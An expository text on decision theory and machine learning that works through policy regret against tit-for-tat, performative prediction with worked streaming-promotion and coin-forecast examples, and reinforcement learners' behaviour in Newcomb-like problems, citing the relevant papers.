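Ordinary regret and policy regret can differ greatly against an opponent who plays *tit-for-tat*, staying silent in the first round and then copying the player's previous move. Over T rounds, a player who always confesses goes free in the first and serves five years for each of the others, 5(T − 1) in all. If she had stayed silent throughout and her opponent's moves had not changed, she would have served one year for the first round and eight for each of the others, so she has no ordinary regret. But her opponent would have responded to her silence by staying silent too, and she would have served only T years. Her policy regret is therefore 5(T − 1) − T = 4T − 5.

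| Strategy over T rounds (at least two) | Years served | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always confess | 5(T − 1) | 0 | 4T − 5 |
| Always stay silent | T | T | 0 |

Over ten rounds, the first player serves 45 years and the second serves 10, yet only the second has any ordinary regret. Her regret is measured against someone who confesses every round while the opponent responds as if that person had stayed silent. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) asks whether having no policy regret implies having no ordinary regret, and against tit-for-tat it doesn't.

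Arora and colleagues noted that an algorithm can even keep its regret low by provoking the opponent. If some action always leads to the maximum loss in the next round, whatever the player then does, an algorithm that keeps repeating it has low regret despite its high losses, because every alternative looks just as bad.

Policy regret compares the player only with people who repeat one action, so it leaves out the slightly better plan of staying silent until the last round and then confessing, which gives a total sentence of T − 1 years.

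Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent. For any algorithm, there is an action y that it chooses first with some probability p > 0. The opponent imposes no loss in round one, then a loss of 1 in every later round if the first action was y, and no loss otherwise. The algorithm has no information in round one about this rule. Over T rounds, its expected loss is p(T − 1), while someone who always played a different action would lose nothing. Policy regret therefore grows in proportion to T, although ordinary regret is zero, because the loss in each round is the same whichever action the algorithm takes in that round.

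A learning algorithm can do better against an opponent that reacts only to the last m actions, as tit-for-tat does with m equal to 1. Arora and colleagues repeat each action for a batch of τ rounds and give the algorithm only the batch's average loss. Against tit-for-tat, a batch of 100 silent rounds that follows a confession brings 8 + 99 = 107 years in prison, or 1.07 per round. A batch of 100 confessions that follows silence brings 99 × 5 = 495 years, or 4.95 per round. The algorithm therefore receives a lower average loss for silence, because the opponent has time to respond within each batch.

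If the original algorithm's regret after J decisions is at most R(J), the policy regret of the batched version is at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

The first term is the original regret, with each decision now lasting τ rounds. The second allows for up to m rounds at the start of each batch in which the opponent is still reacting to the previous batch. The third covers any rounds left over. Longer batches reduce the second term but increase the other two. With the best choice of τ, an algorithm whose regret grows like T^q has policy regret that grows like T^(1/(2−q)).

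For a choice among a fixed number of actions, a standard algorithm has q = 1/2, so its policy regret grows like T^(2/3). Ignoring constant factors, its policy regret over a million rounds is 10,000, compared with 1,000 if it grew like T^(1/2), but that is still only 0.01 per round. For a continuous range of actions, policy regret grows like T^(4/5) if the losses are convex and T^(3/4) if they are linear.

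### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, called such predictions *performative*. They represented a predictive model by its adjustable settings, θ, and wrote D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people act on that model's predictions. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on a data point z, its *performative risk* is its average loss on the data it gives rise to:

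PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if, on the data that results from deploying it, no other model would have a lower loss. Testing for stability means changing the model while holding the data fixed, just as testing for a Nash equilibrium means changing one player's strategy while holding the others' fixed.

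Suppose a streaming service is deciding how heavily to promote a show. Let θ be the amount of promotion and z a viewer's interest in the show. Promotion earns zθ and costs θ²/2, so the loss is

ℓ(z; θ) = −zθ + θ²/2

Promotion also makes viewers more interested, so the mean of z is 1 + θ/4. If the service treats the current mean as fixed, the best θ equals that mean, so each retraining on new data changes θ to 1 + θ/4. Starting from 0, θ goes to 1, 1.25, 1.3125 and so on, converging to 4/3, where the average loss is −8/9, or about −0.889.

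If the service instead allows for its effect on viewers, its performative risk is

PR(θ) = −(1 + θ/4)θ + θ²/2 = −θ + θ²/4

This loss is lowest at θ = 2, where it is −1. But a service that starts at 2 and keeps retraining won't stay there. When θ = 2, the mean of z is 1.5, and on those data changing θ to 1.5 appears to lower the loss to −1.125. Once viewers respond to the reduced promotion, the loss is about −0.94, and further retraining raises it to −0.889.

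This case is closer to the student's mistake than to Newcomb's problem. The promotion causes the interest, so evidential and causal decision theory both favour θ = 2. Perdomo and colleagues interpret D(θ) as the distribution that would result from setting θ by intervention.

They proved that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth (its slope changes gradually) and strongly convex (it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount), and if the data are not too sensitive to the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

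In the streaming example, suppose the mean of z is 1 + εθ, where ε sets the sensitivity. Each retraining multiplies the distance between θ and the stable point by ε, so θ converges if ε is between −1 and 1. If ε is 2, θ goes from 0 to 1, 3, 7 and 15, and keeps growing.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that, under similar conditions, stable and optimal models lie near each other, though how near depends on the problem. If ε is 0.4, retraining still converges, to a θ of about 1.67 with a loss of about −1.39, but the optimal θ is 5, with a loss of −2.5. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, emphasised that stable models can be far from optimal. They found conditions under which performative risk is itself convex, and developed methods for minimising it directly. A practical advantage of retraining is that the service doesn't need to know how viewers respond to promotion,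 whereas finding the optimum requires learning something about D(θ).

The optimum isn't always what one would want from a forecaster, either. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias moves towards the forecast. In one version, the chance of heads is 0.7 + 0.2θ when the forecast is 0.5 + θ. The stable forecast is 0.75, and the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. The forecast with the lowest average squared error is about 0.83, although the coin then lands heads only about 77% of the time. By exaggerating, the forecaster makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict. The stable forecast would be more useful to someone who wanted to know the chance of heads.

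*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the work that followed, compares the problem to a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then responds. A leader who anticipates the response chooses the optimum, while one who keeps adjusting to the latest response can settle only at a stable point. The survey also notes that several stable points may exist, so the one that retraining reaches can depend on where it started.

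### Learning by trial and error in Newcomb-like settings

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it gets. A value-based learner estimates the reward each action will bring, keeps updating these estimates, and increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when the rewards also depend on the learner's *policy*, the probabilities with which it picks each action.

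They imagined a company testing driverless cars. Each day the cars are randomly set to drive either carefully or aggressively, and other drivers don't know which. Careful driving does better, because it prevents enough accidents to make up for the slower journeys. But if the company then makes all its cars drive carefully all the time, other drivers learn that they can safely cut the cars off. Journeys become much slower than in the test, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The test compared the two styles while other drivers' expectations stayed the same.

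In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the learner's probability p of taking one box and fills the opaque box with probability p. The opaque box is worth 10 if full, and the transparent box is worth 5. Taking one box therefore has an expected reward of 10p, and taking both has one of 10p + 5. The expected reward of the whole policy is

p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The best policy is to always take one box, which gives a reward of 10. But whatever p is, taking both boxes gives the learner 5 more than taking one, so it learns to take both and ends up with 5.

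Bell and colleagues proved that a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy if two conditions hold. Its estimates must become accurate for whatever policy it settles on, including for actions it has stopped favouring, and it must end up picking the actions with the highest estimates. Occasionally trying one box doesn't teach the learner to prefer it, because the predictor responds to the overall policy, which rare experiments hardly change. A learner that stops experimenting too early could settle on any single action, including taking one box.

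Reinforcement learning does not always agree with CDT, however. If the predictor forecasts each individual choice with fixed accuracy, and the learner can't randomise in a way that the predictor fails to foresee, the learner faces an ordinary learning problem and learns to take one box because that usually pays more. Bell and colleagues also cite earlier work in which learners assign values to whole policies and end up with the one that EDT ranks highest. The choice a learner settles on in Newcomb's problem therefore depends on what it assigns values to and on what the predictor responds to.

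If the learner plays a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, the ratifiable policies are exactly those that form a Nash equilibrium when both players follow them. Suppose both players get a reward of 2 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B, and 0 otherwise. If the learner chooses A less than a third of the time, B gives a higher average reward, so the learner can settle on B and get 1 instead of the 2 it would get by settling on A.

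Some learners never settle on a policy. In a version of Death in Damascus with no travel costs, where Death knows the traveller's policy, the only ratifiable policy, which is also the best, is to choose each city half the time. But a learner that almost always takes the action with the highest estimate can't divide its choices evenly, so it keeps switching between cities. In simulations of a similar problem, learners that chose more randomly, and reduced that randomness slowly enough, reliably reached the right mixture. In a game of rock-paper-scissors where the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning, and the opponent copies the learner's probabilities, simulated learners kept switching between actions. Bell and colleagues suspected that these learners would never settle, but couldn't prove it.

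*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes environments that contain a copy of the learner and can use it to determine how the learner would behave in any situation. One responds to what the learner would have done if all its past rewards had been zero.

CDT could also recommend taking one box if the predictor works by simulating the agent and she can't tell whether she is the real agent or the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If she is real, it costs her $1,000. With a credence of one half in each, taking one box is better by 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500.

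In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) asked how far this approach extends when other parts of the world can depend on the agent's policy in almost any way. If these responses vary smoothly with the policy, they showed how the agent can assign credences about who and where she is so that CDT permits the policy she would have wanted to commit to in advance. CDT may also permit other policies. If the responses can jump suddenly, no reasonable assignment works in every case.

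Such credences make sense if the predictor runs a detailed simulation. They are harder to justify if it has only read the agent's DNA, because she doesn't seem to be something that could be her DNA. Cooper and colleagues suggest that perhaps she should identify with anything she believes will act exactly as she does, but a two-boxer has little reason to accept this.

According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), a paper on learners that plan for the worst case, agents that follow either CDT or EDT do not accurately capture the causal structure of Newcomb's problem. A causal decision theorist would deny this for the original problem, which stipulates that the choice has no effect on what is in the box. The criticism is more plausible for a program whose policy the predictor has read, because the policy then affects both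 what the program does and what is in the box. A learner that assigns values only to single actions misses the second effect.
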